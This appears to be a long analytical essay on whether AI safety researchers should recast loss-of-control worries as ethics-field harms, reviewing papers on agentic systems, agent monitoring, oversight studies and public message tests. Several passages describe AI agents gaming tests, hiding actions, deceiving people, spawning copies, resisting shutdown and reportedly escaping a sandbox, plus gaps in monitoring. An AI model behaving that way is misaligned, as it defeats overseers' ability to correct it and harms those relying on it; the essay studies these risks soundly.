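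Their first examples of harm would also have been familiar. A single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Social media companies use reinforcement learning to recommend content, and a system rewarded for long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users want. The second example especially helps the argument because it shows readers a misdirected goal in an ordinary product before introducing the idea of an AI that resists being switched off.

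The word "agency" was more likely to draw objections. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build these systems and the often exploited workers the systems depend on. Chan and colleagues strongly agree about the people and the workers, but argue that if researchers rule out agency in AI systems from the start, nobody will be able to recognise "when we are giving up our agency to them". They keep agency separate from responsibility by comparing developers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. On this view, an author can explain why the wholesaler's agent hid the money and still hold the firm and the developer responsible.

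They also reply to the charge of technological determinism, the assumption that AI development is inevitable and decides what happens to society. They argue that ceding decisions to AI would be a human choice, and that someone can campaign to ban a system while also studying how to limit its harm in case the campaign fails. They concede that such study might itself make the technology look inevitable, and recommend "being thoughtful in the framing of one's work" to avoid this. They were therefore openly considering framing, at least on this point. To the objection that many AI products do not work, they reply that companies keep deploying them anyway.

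Chan and colleagues give about as much space to concentrated power as to humanity's general loss of power. They expect large companies, which already produced most of the large-scale results in machine learning, to profit most from agents. Burrell and Fourcade's "coding elite" could then extend its influence to work that algorithms could not yet do, such as running a business or deciding national economic policy.

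The title page credits three of the 22 authors, Alan Chan, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, with major contributions to the project's direction and framing. In the acknowledgements, Chan reports money from Open Philanthropy, for which Carlsmith wrote his report, and from the Effective Ventures Foundation. Yawen Duan reports funding from Longview Philanthropy, and two others list fellowships, scholarships and trusts. None of this shows why the authors chose their words. Shalaleh Rismani, another author, had worked on the AIES taxonomy of sociotechnical harms, so at least one author already knew the vocabulary of fairness research.

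The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where one author worked and three others had been interns, described the paper to safety researchers in much the same way on its website. In its announcement, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), CHAI lists the four marks and answers the question of whether AI systems are "just another tool" with "not when we give them agency!" The announcement does not mention extinction either.

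### Scale, permanence and likelihood

Carlsmith's argument ends with nearly all of humanity permanently out of power. Chan and colleagues define collective self-governance broadly enough to include a small local community, so a town that lost control of its planning decisions would count as disempowered. They describe some harms as long-lasting and hard to fix, but not as permanent, and they give no probabilities. They write only that it is uncertain whether systems will seek power without instructions, and that early evidence does not rule it out.

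The paper's claim that researchers should anticipate harms from increasingly agentic systems does not depend on any of this. A reasonable chance of serious harm is enough to justify it, just as a city can justify a fire brigade without predicting that the whole city will burn down. Including a figure for the risk of extinction would have added a much more disputed claim.

The omissions matter more for the remedies. Chan and colleagues suggest simulations and small trials before deployment, documents recording what a system appears to be optimising, and limits on computing power to slow development. They also propose banning systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and the military. These ideas suit the original threat fairly well, because a limit on agency applies however honest the user is. But regulators often improve safety rules after a failure,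 and they could not do that after a permanent loss of control. The proposed ban would also miss the wholesaler, which is outside those sectors, and an AI company using a powerful system in its own laboratory.

### Keeping watch on agents

Later conference papers addressed the more practical problem of how anyone would notice what an agent was doing. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, another FAccT paper, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) condense the four marks into a single definition of agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction. Chan, Krueger and Nitarshan Rajkumar worked on both papers.

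The 2024 paper assesses three kinds of measure. With identifiers, a bank or website would know that it was dealing with an agent, and perhaps whose agent it was. Activity logs would help investigators work out what had happened. Real-time monitoring would let the company running an agent step in when the agent misbehaved. It could flag an agent that moved large sums, used a lot of computing power or ran many sub-agents, and pause it until the user confirmed that this was intended. The wholesaler's agent would show all three warning signs.

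These measures fit loss of control better than most of the proposals from 2023, but they come with less explanation of the danger. Chan and colleagues want to flag growing influence because it would magnify the effects of a failure. They attribute failures to causes such as design flaws and attacks. They explain how to spot an agent gathering resources but not why it might do so, and they do not discuss reward hacking or instrumental goals.

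They acknowledge that nobody has a method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent, and that an agent could avoid identification by using a website the way a person would. The copies on the wholesaler's rented machines might therefore escape notice unless the owners of those machines were also watching. But a handful of companies dominate the market for computing power, so asking them to monitor their customers would mean monitoring much of society. As with merging AI projects, the remedy for one danger would worsen another.

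Several researchers have since studied what oversight involves in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a FAccT paper, documents 30 widely used agents. Its inclusion criteria draw on the 2023 paper. One requirement is that a system can pursue high-level objectives such as "make money", the kind of open-ended request that Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems should refuse.

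Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously did not. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found that developers shared much more about capabilities than about safety. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with companies and did not test the agents, so some undocumented safeguards may exist, though customers would have no way to check.

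Staufer and colleagues also name the danger directly in the newer paper. They write that people often cite highly capable agents as a risk factor for "AI loss of control events", and they use the word "existential" when describing what leading companies test for. They don't explain how control might be lost, so the 2023 paper still explains the danger much better, even though it avoids these terms.

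*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also from FAccT 2026, shows how people supervise agents when they are busy. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents. They gave the agents instructions in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agents work in real time. One developer said of an agent's intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between."

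To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that its code was correct.
- They skimmed its output for signs of trouble.
- They trusted it more when they knew little about the subject.

Each check is sensible when the agent only makes mistakes. But an agent that games its tests would pass the second check, and one that hides its actions could write an excellent plan. The wholesaler's staff made the same mistake with the quarterly reports. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for this problem, which is that reward hacking can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. Their sample was small, 12 of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, and the agents were doing fairly small tasks in the summer of 2025. But the participants were experienced users,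 and less experienced ones would probably do worse.

Other recent work supports the point that checking outputs is not enough. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about accountability for chatbots do not carry over to agents, because nobody reviews each step an agent takes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that supervisors need to know who controlled each part of the work and when somebody could have intervened. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, observes that when people give an agent goals, they also give it room to decide how to pursue them. The study is describing underspecification in different words, and it comes from an institute that had stressed harms already happening and has no history of worrying about rogue AI.

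### The forecasts of 2023

Chan and colleagues thought that more computing power and data would probably make systems "appreciably more agentic", even without a breakthrough, but they did not claim that anything far beyond the prototypes of the time was coming soon. One such prototype was ACT-1, which its developer said could find and buy an item online from a single text command. Chan and colleagues also accepted that language models could be poor at planning, and that researchers might never overcome this.

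Progress has been much faster than they were willing to claim. By late 2026 the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The literature-review system has become an ordinary product, and 12 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are marketed for doing research or synthesizing information. A day is still very short compared with the wholesaler's five years, so long-term planning remains the mark of agency with the most room to grow.

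The evidence of unwanted behaviour is also stronger than in 2023, when Chan and colleagues cited a language model that expressed a wish to avoid being shut down. In AISI's July 2026 evaluation, some agents deceived people without being told to, though apparently only to complete a task.

Chan and colleagues also expected that developers, under pressure to deploy, would either overcome the remaining barriers or ignore them. On the AI Agent Index website, Staufer and colleagues report that 13 of their 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and that developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them, so this only weakly supports the forecast.

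## Whether recasting wins acceptance

FAccT published Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper on agency, which never mentions extinction, but that doesn't show that the omission helped. Publication, citation, collaboration between the two fields and influence on the public or policy are different kinds of acceptance, and each needs its own evidence because one doesn't guarantee the others. The evidence about the public is by far the best.

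### Publication

Chan and colleagues kept the word "existential" out of the body of their accepted paper, but AIES accepted a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen with "existential risk" in its title. The two papers went to different conferences and differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether the wording affected acceptance.

A longer list of successes would not help much without a list of rejections. Suppose a conference accepts 6 of 30 papers that recast loss of control and 2 of 4 that argue for it openly. A reader of the proceedings would count six successes against two and recommend recasting, although the open papers did better (50% against 20%). These numbers are invented, and the real ones could just as easily favour recasting. Even acceptance rates could mislead if experienced authors, who write better papers, are more likely to recast. A programme committee could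 test whether recasting helps by sending recast and open versions of the same paper to randomly chosen reviewers who had agreed to take part.

### Citation and collaboration

Ethics researchers cite these papers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* used Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work on race dynamics in its review of ethics guidelines. Dhanorkar and colleagues cited the 2023 agency paper for reward hacking in their study of people who supervise coding agents, so part of the original threat model reached an ethics audience along with the paper's vocabulary. Citations also go the other way, as when Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about permanent disempowerment, cite Leggett's AIES paper on corporations.

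A few traceable citations can't show whether a paper's readers come mostly from ethics or from safety. That would require sorting all the citing papers by field, excluding self-citations, and checking why each one cites the paper. For example, Chan's 2024 paper on monitoring agents reuses the four marks of agency, but three people worked on both papers. Readers can also adopt a definition while ignoring the argument it was meant to support.

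It is hard to tell whether recasting leads to collaboration or results from it. AI Safety Support helped introduce Bucknall to Dori-Hacohen, and Chan's 21 co-authors on the agency paper included a researcher who had worked on an AIES taxonomy of harms. In both cases, people from different backgrounds came together before writing the paper. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations are within one camp, but this figure does not separate authors who recast from those who do not. Comparing authors' collaborators before and after a recast paper would be more informative.

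### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

If talk of extinction made people care less about discrimination or lost jobs, authors would have a good reason to avoid it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

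One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

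The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. These values include an adjustment, presumably because the study tested 69 hypotheses.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
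| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction would lower the ratings of immediate harm. The only such drop, of 0.42 in the second study, did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than their title. In the University of Zurich statement *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically"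 come at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, declaring that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The headline experiments do not fully answer the distraction objection, which is largely about limited resources. Participants' rating both kinds of harm ten out of ten does not show how a funder would divide a fixed budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of extinction might distract indirectly, by increasing hype and investment that then draw attention from present harms. It doubts the first step, since ChatGPT is a simpler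 explanation for the investment, but headline experiments cannot settle this question either.

The participants also were not conference reviewers. A reviewer might read a paper on extinction, remain just as worried about biased software, and still reject the paper as speculative.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Even if warnings about extinction don't harm other causes, they could still fail to move anyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the warnings have failed, and that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise. The four authors work in advocacy and communications at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They openly want to reduce catastrophic risk, and hope public anger over present harms will lead to rules that help with both.

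Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

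This method is good at ranking messages but does not show how many people the most or least popular would persuade, since nobody had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. The abstract says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six in the results for people aged 18 to 24.

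Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. People therefore seem about as willing to say they are worried about loss of control as about jobs, and any difference is in what they would do about it.

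The paper suggests that this difference arises because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. It acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI warnings.

The route from public concern to policy is uncertain too. Outrage over a chatbot's role in a suicide might lead to mandatory safety testing and independent audits, which could also reveal that a model has a misaligned goal. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the outrage might instead lead only to age limits for chatbots. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a movement built on everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. In the same article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress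 will legislate on AI anyway, and that people who stay out of politics will have no say in the result.

### Loss of control against its usual substitutes

Recasting usually changes the cause of a catastrophe, while replacing extinction with job losses changes the harm. Two studies come closer to comparing loss of control with misuse, race dynamics and power concentration.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* measured how much different arguments raised people's estimates of the risk from AI. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also from AI Impacts, sets out the reasoning behind those arguments. One of them, "catastrophic tools", is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them.

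In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. The results are broadly similar, though the survey measures existing worries more than how persuasive an argument is.

| Cause of danger | AI Impacts: effect on estimated risk | Travis M.: rank among 16 concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Among the largest (catastrophic tools) | 2nd (scams and manipulation) |
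| Concentrated power | Among the largest (people with more power making choices others find catastrophic) | 3rd (authoritarian control), 5th (concentration of power) |
| Races | Among the smallest (competition) | Not included |
| Loss of control | Among the largest for AI that moves too fast for people, smaller for AI agents with bad goals | 7th (ceding control to AI), 13th (superintelligence) |

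Arguments about misuse and power concentration did better than those about a rogue agent in both studies, which is some support for recasting. Arguments about races did badly, but a paper about races won a prize at AIES, so what persuades the public may be a poor guide to what persuades reviewers. AI Impacts observed that the arguments it considered weakest generally had the least effect. Its argument about competition is very abstract and does not mention, for example, a company skipping safety tests to beat a rival, so a more concrete version might have done better.

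Travis M. also tested whether more explanation helps by giving about half the participants a longer description of each problem. For superintelligence, these participants read that a system told to make as much money as possible would try to prevent anyone from stopping it. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher with the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this is an average over all 16 problems, so the explanation of superintelligence may have worked better or worse than the rest.

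*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them over the next five years. 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. No other area was chosen more often. An author who writes about either subject will find some readers already worried about it, but the survey doesn't show that those readers would object to a page on loss of control.

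Citing a real incident may matter more for acceptance than the choice of cause. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions to a script about AI risk. The July script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", an isolated test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants who heard this version no longer dismissed future catastrophe as fearmongering.

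The story is about a system slipping out of control, so the script became more persuasive by describing that danger more directly. This evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and its summary gives no scores. Still, AI Impacts likewise found that expert opinion was the least effective argument. An author facing FAccT's rule against "purely hypothetical" work might gain more from citing a documented incident than from renaming the danger.

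### The 2023 extinction statement

Open warnings have also won a great deal of attention, and existential risk from AI has reached political agendas without having to be recast as something else. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Big bang, low bar* describes how existential risk reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year, before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November.

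Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of people supported the statement and 26% did not. The most common reason for disagreeing, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. However, agreement did not lead to sustained interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared but remained rare, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the news covered suicides linked to AI. They recognise that search data are a rough guide.

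The statement also doesn't explain how extinction would happen, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it. Its success shows that people will accept an open claim about the scale of the danger, but not that they accept Carlsmith's reasons for it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closer to testing the argument itself. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made his case in a short talk at Harvard, then answered objections and questions. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their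 estimates and two lowered them.

People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the study had no comparison group that heard a recast version. But it does show that newcomers can respond well to an undisguised argument. The experts' reaction may be the better guide to how reviewers would respond, though ten experts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The remedy can also be popular without recasting the risk. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Agreeing to an off switch is easy when a pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks, but the result suggests that people readily understand the need to be able to stop a machine.

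### Borrowed words

Recasting could even make acceptance less likely. An ethics researcher who studies power and accountability may notice when a safety paper adopts those words but keeps the same assumptions, experts and research agenda. The researcher could reasonably suspect that the authors wanted the field's approval more than its advice. None of the message tests measured this reaction, because they were run on the public, who have no professional stake in these words.

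In a 2023 Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that a mainly technical approach to safety was inadequate. They called for a sociotechnical approach that studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. In their view, no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count or whose values a system should follow. They also wanted public debate about whether anyone should build extremely powerful systems.

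Changing the vocabulary meets none of these demands. A safety researcher could rewrite the wholesaler's story for FAccT, replacing "rogue agent" with "accountability gap", and still assume that engineers will choose the agent's goal and decide when it is safe. Lazar and Nelson would have the same complaint about that version. Another researcher might keep the term "rogue agent" but ask the firm's clerks and suppliers what they stood to lose, who should be able to stop the agent, and whether the firm needed it at all. That paper would be much closer to what Lazar and Nelson asked for, and it could still explain why the agent hid the money.

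## Whether authors should state the concern behind the paper

An author who fears loss of control would still have to decide whether to tell readers so, even if recasting reliably got papers accepted. Safety researchers have argued about this for years, mostly on internet forums and with politicians and the public in mind. Conference papers differ slightly because their readers expect authors to state assumptions and limits.

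### "AI accidents"

In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, an early proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sharkey (2017) suggested that safety researchers talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". "AI risk" could mean any danger from AI, but safety researchers often used it to mean only a catastrophic accident. As a result, people who doubted the catastrophe but worried about smaller failures seemed to reject the whole subject.

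The word "accident" would put everyone's worries on one scale, from racist software in the courts, to a household robot that cooks the cat when asked for dinner, to an extremely capable machine with a badly designed objective. Sharkey expected the word to show newcomers that AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. It would also help officials who might feel foolish bringing up superintelligence, since a discussion of accidents would include the largest ones unless somebody ruled them out.

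Sharkey openly treated the choice of terms as a matter of persuasion, like choosing between "gun control" and "gun violence prevention". One commenter warned that appealing but imprecise language would lead to a "motte-and-bailey", in which people defend a mild claim when challenged but otherwise act on a stronger one. For example, a laboratory might ask a ministry for money to prevent AI accidents, then spend it on controlling superintelligence. If an official objected, the laboratory's director could defend the goal of preventing accidents, which the official already shares.

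Commenters also objected that "accident" sounds like a single departure from normal behaviour, whereas the fear is that a capable system would do harm by working normally. Robotics departments might relabel ordinary work on collisions as safety research to attract money, much as chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology. Krueger later complained that "accident" also excuses careless developers.

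A reply in the same discussion was that the difference between small and catastrophic accidents remains when the name changes. That is true if authors keep the adjective, since "catastrophic AI accidents" reframes the danger without hiding it. If they write only "accidents", each reader can imagine a different size, which invites the confusion the commenter predicted.

### The case for leaving it out

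The argument for recasting without explanation has three premises:

1. Whether an argument is sound does not depend on why its author made it.
2. Writers may properly confine themselves to what their audience can assess.
3. Progress on a problem that two groups share helps both, whatever their reasons for working on it.

If all three are true, an author who mainly fears misalignment may publish a good paper on races and never mention misalignment.

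The first premise is most convincing for mathematics. Anyone can check the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams without knowing what the researchers feared. Omissions are harder to check, and knowing an author's motive would help readers find them. The model assumes that a fully careful team never causes a disaster. A reader who learned that an author privately thought this false would examine that assumption first, though the motive would not count against the derivation.

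*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives some support to the second premise. Critch and Krueger observe that most work relevant to human survival also bears on smaller problems of safety and ethics, so authors tend to make it concrete by explaining it through those problems. They call this overlap "a feature, not a bug". A FAccT reviewer can judge a study of how companies shorten safety tests, but may have no good way to judge a forecast about superintelligence. However, authors can omit an argument and still tell readers it exists, as Brundage and colleagues did in their report on malicious use.

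The third premise has the most developed defence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. Under such an agreement, people who disagree about fundamentals can adopt a common policy when the disagreement looks hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. One example they give is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In AI, one researcher may want more caution about publishing dangerous findings because criminals could exploit vulnerable people, and another because of what much more advanced systems might do later, but both can support the same rules. Stix and Maas also expect policymakers to listen more to a united field, citing the scientists whose agreement on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

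Such agreements have plenty to cover. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers' work on accountability and safety researchers' work on scalable oversight both concern how people can reliably supervise machines.

But Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. Suppose several groups campaign together against a race between AI companies, and the government then offers to merge the companies into one closely guarded national project. Those who feared only the race may be satisfied, but those who feared the companies' power will object, and those who feared misalignment will ask whether anyone can correct the system. Stix and Maas also warn that agreeing too soon might cut short a conversation that would have led the groups to prefer a different policy.

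The parties to an incompletely theorized agreement know that they disagree and choose to set the disagreement aside. If one party hides its concern, the other doesn't know that there is anything to set aside. The third premise therefore justifies cooperation between people with different motives, but it doesn't justify keeping a motive secret. The other two premises don't show that a sentence about misalignment would make a paper on race dynamics worse. The remaining reason to omit that sentence is tactical, because including it might lead the conference to reject the paper.

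### Naming the danger without proving it

Critch and Krueger stated their concern openly in ARCHES. They put human survival in the title, although people would pursue many of the report's 29 technical research directions for other reasons. They knew of no earlier technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Besides the preference for concrete examples, they attributed this to computer scientists' habit of not writing about the harms of new technology and to the topic's origins in science fiction, which put some academics off.

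They focused on extinction partly because it is a fairly concrete outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid, and they did not try to show that it was likely. They still connected this danger to ethics research by explaining how today's problems of fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of survival if AI grew much more powerful.

Andrew Critch later gave his reasons in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought most people could understand and share the goal of human survival without joining a movement or accepting a theory about the far future. He objected to "AI safety" as a euphemism and a kind of dog whistle whose real meaning only insiders understand. He also denied that existential risk was remote enough to put off. He expected specialists in fields such as cybersecurity to take the subject more seriously as AI became more frightening, so working with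 them need not mean dropping the subject.

Being open about the concern was easier in ARCHES than it would be at FAccT, because Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. But ARCHES shows that an author can state a concern in a sentence or two and leave the much longer defence of it to other work.

### Soares's case for courage

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urged people to say what they actually believe about AI, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence.) In his experience, listeners notice when speakers are ashamed of their own views and treat those views as shameful.

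He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that AI would begin improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had recast loss of control as misuse, though the official was already more alarmed than they sounded.

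Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky give four reasons for plain speaking in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book:

- People are good at spotting dishonesty, and arguments about a problem the speaker considers secondary tend to come out slightly wrong.
- Hiding the concern is probably unnecessary, since frank conversations have gone better than attempts to redirect attention.
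- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may be too little time to lead people to the subject by easy stages.

They accept that bioterrorism and job losses are real problems, and that some remedies overlap.

Soares's main example of people misunderstanding the danger is the response to SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. Soares then noticed national politicians objecting that AI regulation would make it harder to compete with China or would help established companies. He concluded that they had not understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction, and that annual reports were an odd response to such a threat. A friend who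 had helped draft the bill concluded instead that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares admits that the episode fits both explanations.

His other evidence is the reception of the book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached for an endorsement, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. This shows that a blunt message can impress serious people, but most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The friend also pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't prove the same approach would have worked in 2023.

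The best reply came from a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. The commenter argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. They also thought that the actual bill would still have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that he remembered expecting a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this might be hindsight.

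In that exchange the commenter has the better argument about legislation. A law can reduce a danger that its text never mentions, because companies have to obey it whether or not they understand its purpose. A conference paper can't compel anyone and works mainly through what readers learn from it, so leaving out the main danger weakens a paper more than it weakens a bill.

Being candid does not always mean being blunt, either. Another participant, speaking for people who put the chance of disaster at about 25%, did not want to announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly managed stop could make matters worse. The participant drew a comparison with leftists in Iran who had argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end, without knowing what would replace it. For someone with that view, an honest statement has to include the qualifications. Soares would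 probably agree, since he says nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they do not.

### Rhetorical cover

Ethics researchers have their own reason to dislike concealment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one field may use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without really changing their methods, priorities or commitments. A safety researcher might write about workers in a paper on AI races but never consult a worker or support a measure that workers want.

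*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) offers a stricter test, based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his theory, people who want to reach a shared understanding must say things that are true, appropriate and sincerely meant. Someone with a hidden agenda is acting strategically, trying to influence others by something other than a better argument. Westerstrand and colleagues use the test against people who openly warn that AI could cause extinction, whose science and motives they doubt. Stating the concern openly would therefore not win over these critics, but it would let them dispute it, which they cannot do if the author hides it.

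Hiding the concern also gives opponents an easy way to attack a paper. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He has much less patience for organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. When critics raise a new objection, he now considers whether their position is consistent or whether they are promoting whatever might sway people at the time. Ng supports faster AI development and opposes state laws that would limit it, so he would probably have rejected the critics' proposals anyway. But he also calls job losses tragic and AI-enabled warfare alarming, so his letter shows that a discovered motive can discredit a real problem, though not how many neutral readers would lose trust.

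When this framing is called a cover, the usual reply is that people can work on a shared problem for different reasons. *We are fighting a shared battle*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the power of AI companies as the shared problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise distinguish connecting research problems from connecting communities or worldviews, which is harder. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher could, for example, design a better audit together without agreeing about superintelligence.

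This is a good reply to anyone who demands agreement on motives first. It does not excuse concealment, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not use it that way. They want researchers to map their disagreements explicitly and develop a shared vocabulary for them, so that cooperation doesn't produce a false consensus. Their description of cover also suggests that one can test for it, without knowing an author's motives, by checking whether the borrowed concern changed anything the author did.

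### Three authors of one paper

Suppose Ruth, Karim and Joan each submit the same paper to FAccT. They show that companies with a close rival shorten their safety tests, and they recommend an agreement on minimum testing periods. Ruth thinks races are the main danger from AI. Karim thinks misalignment is, and adds a sentence about it. Joan agrees with Karim but conceals it, so her text is identical to Ruth's.

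Like any author, Ruth owes readers sound evidence and an honest account of its limits. She doesn't have to restate a theory she rejects. But if she writes that the agreement would make AI safe, she should be able to answer someone who thinks a careful developer could still lose control of it.

Karim's extra sentence reads: "A developer under no pressure could also lose control of a system, and longer tests might not reveal the fault." A sceptical reader can ignore it, but an official who reads it learns that the agreement would solve only part of the problem. FAccT's rule against purely hypothetical work shouldn't exclude a paper over one sentence, though a hostile reviewer might object. The sentence describes the danger, whereas "The author worries about misalignment" would tell readers more about Karim and less about what the agreement wouldn't solve.

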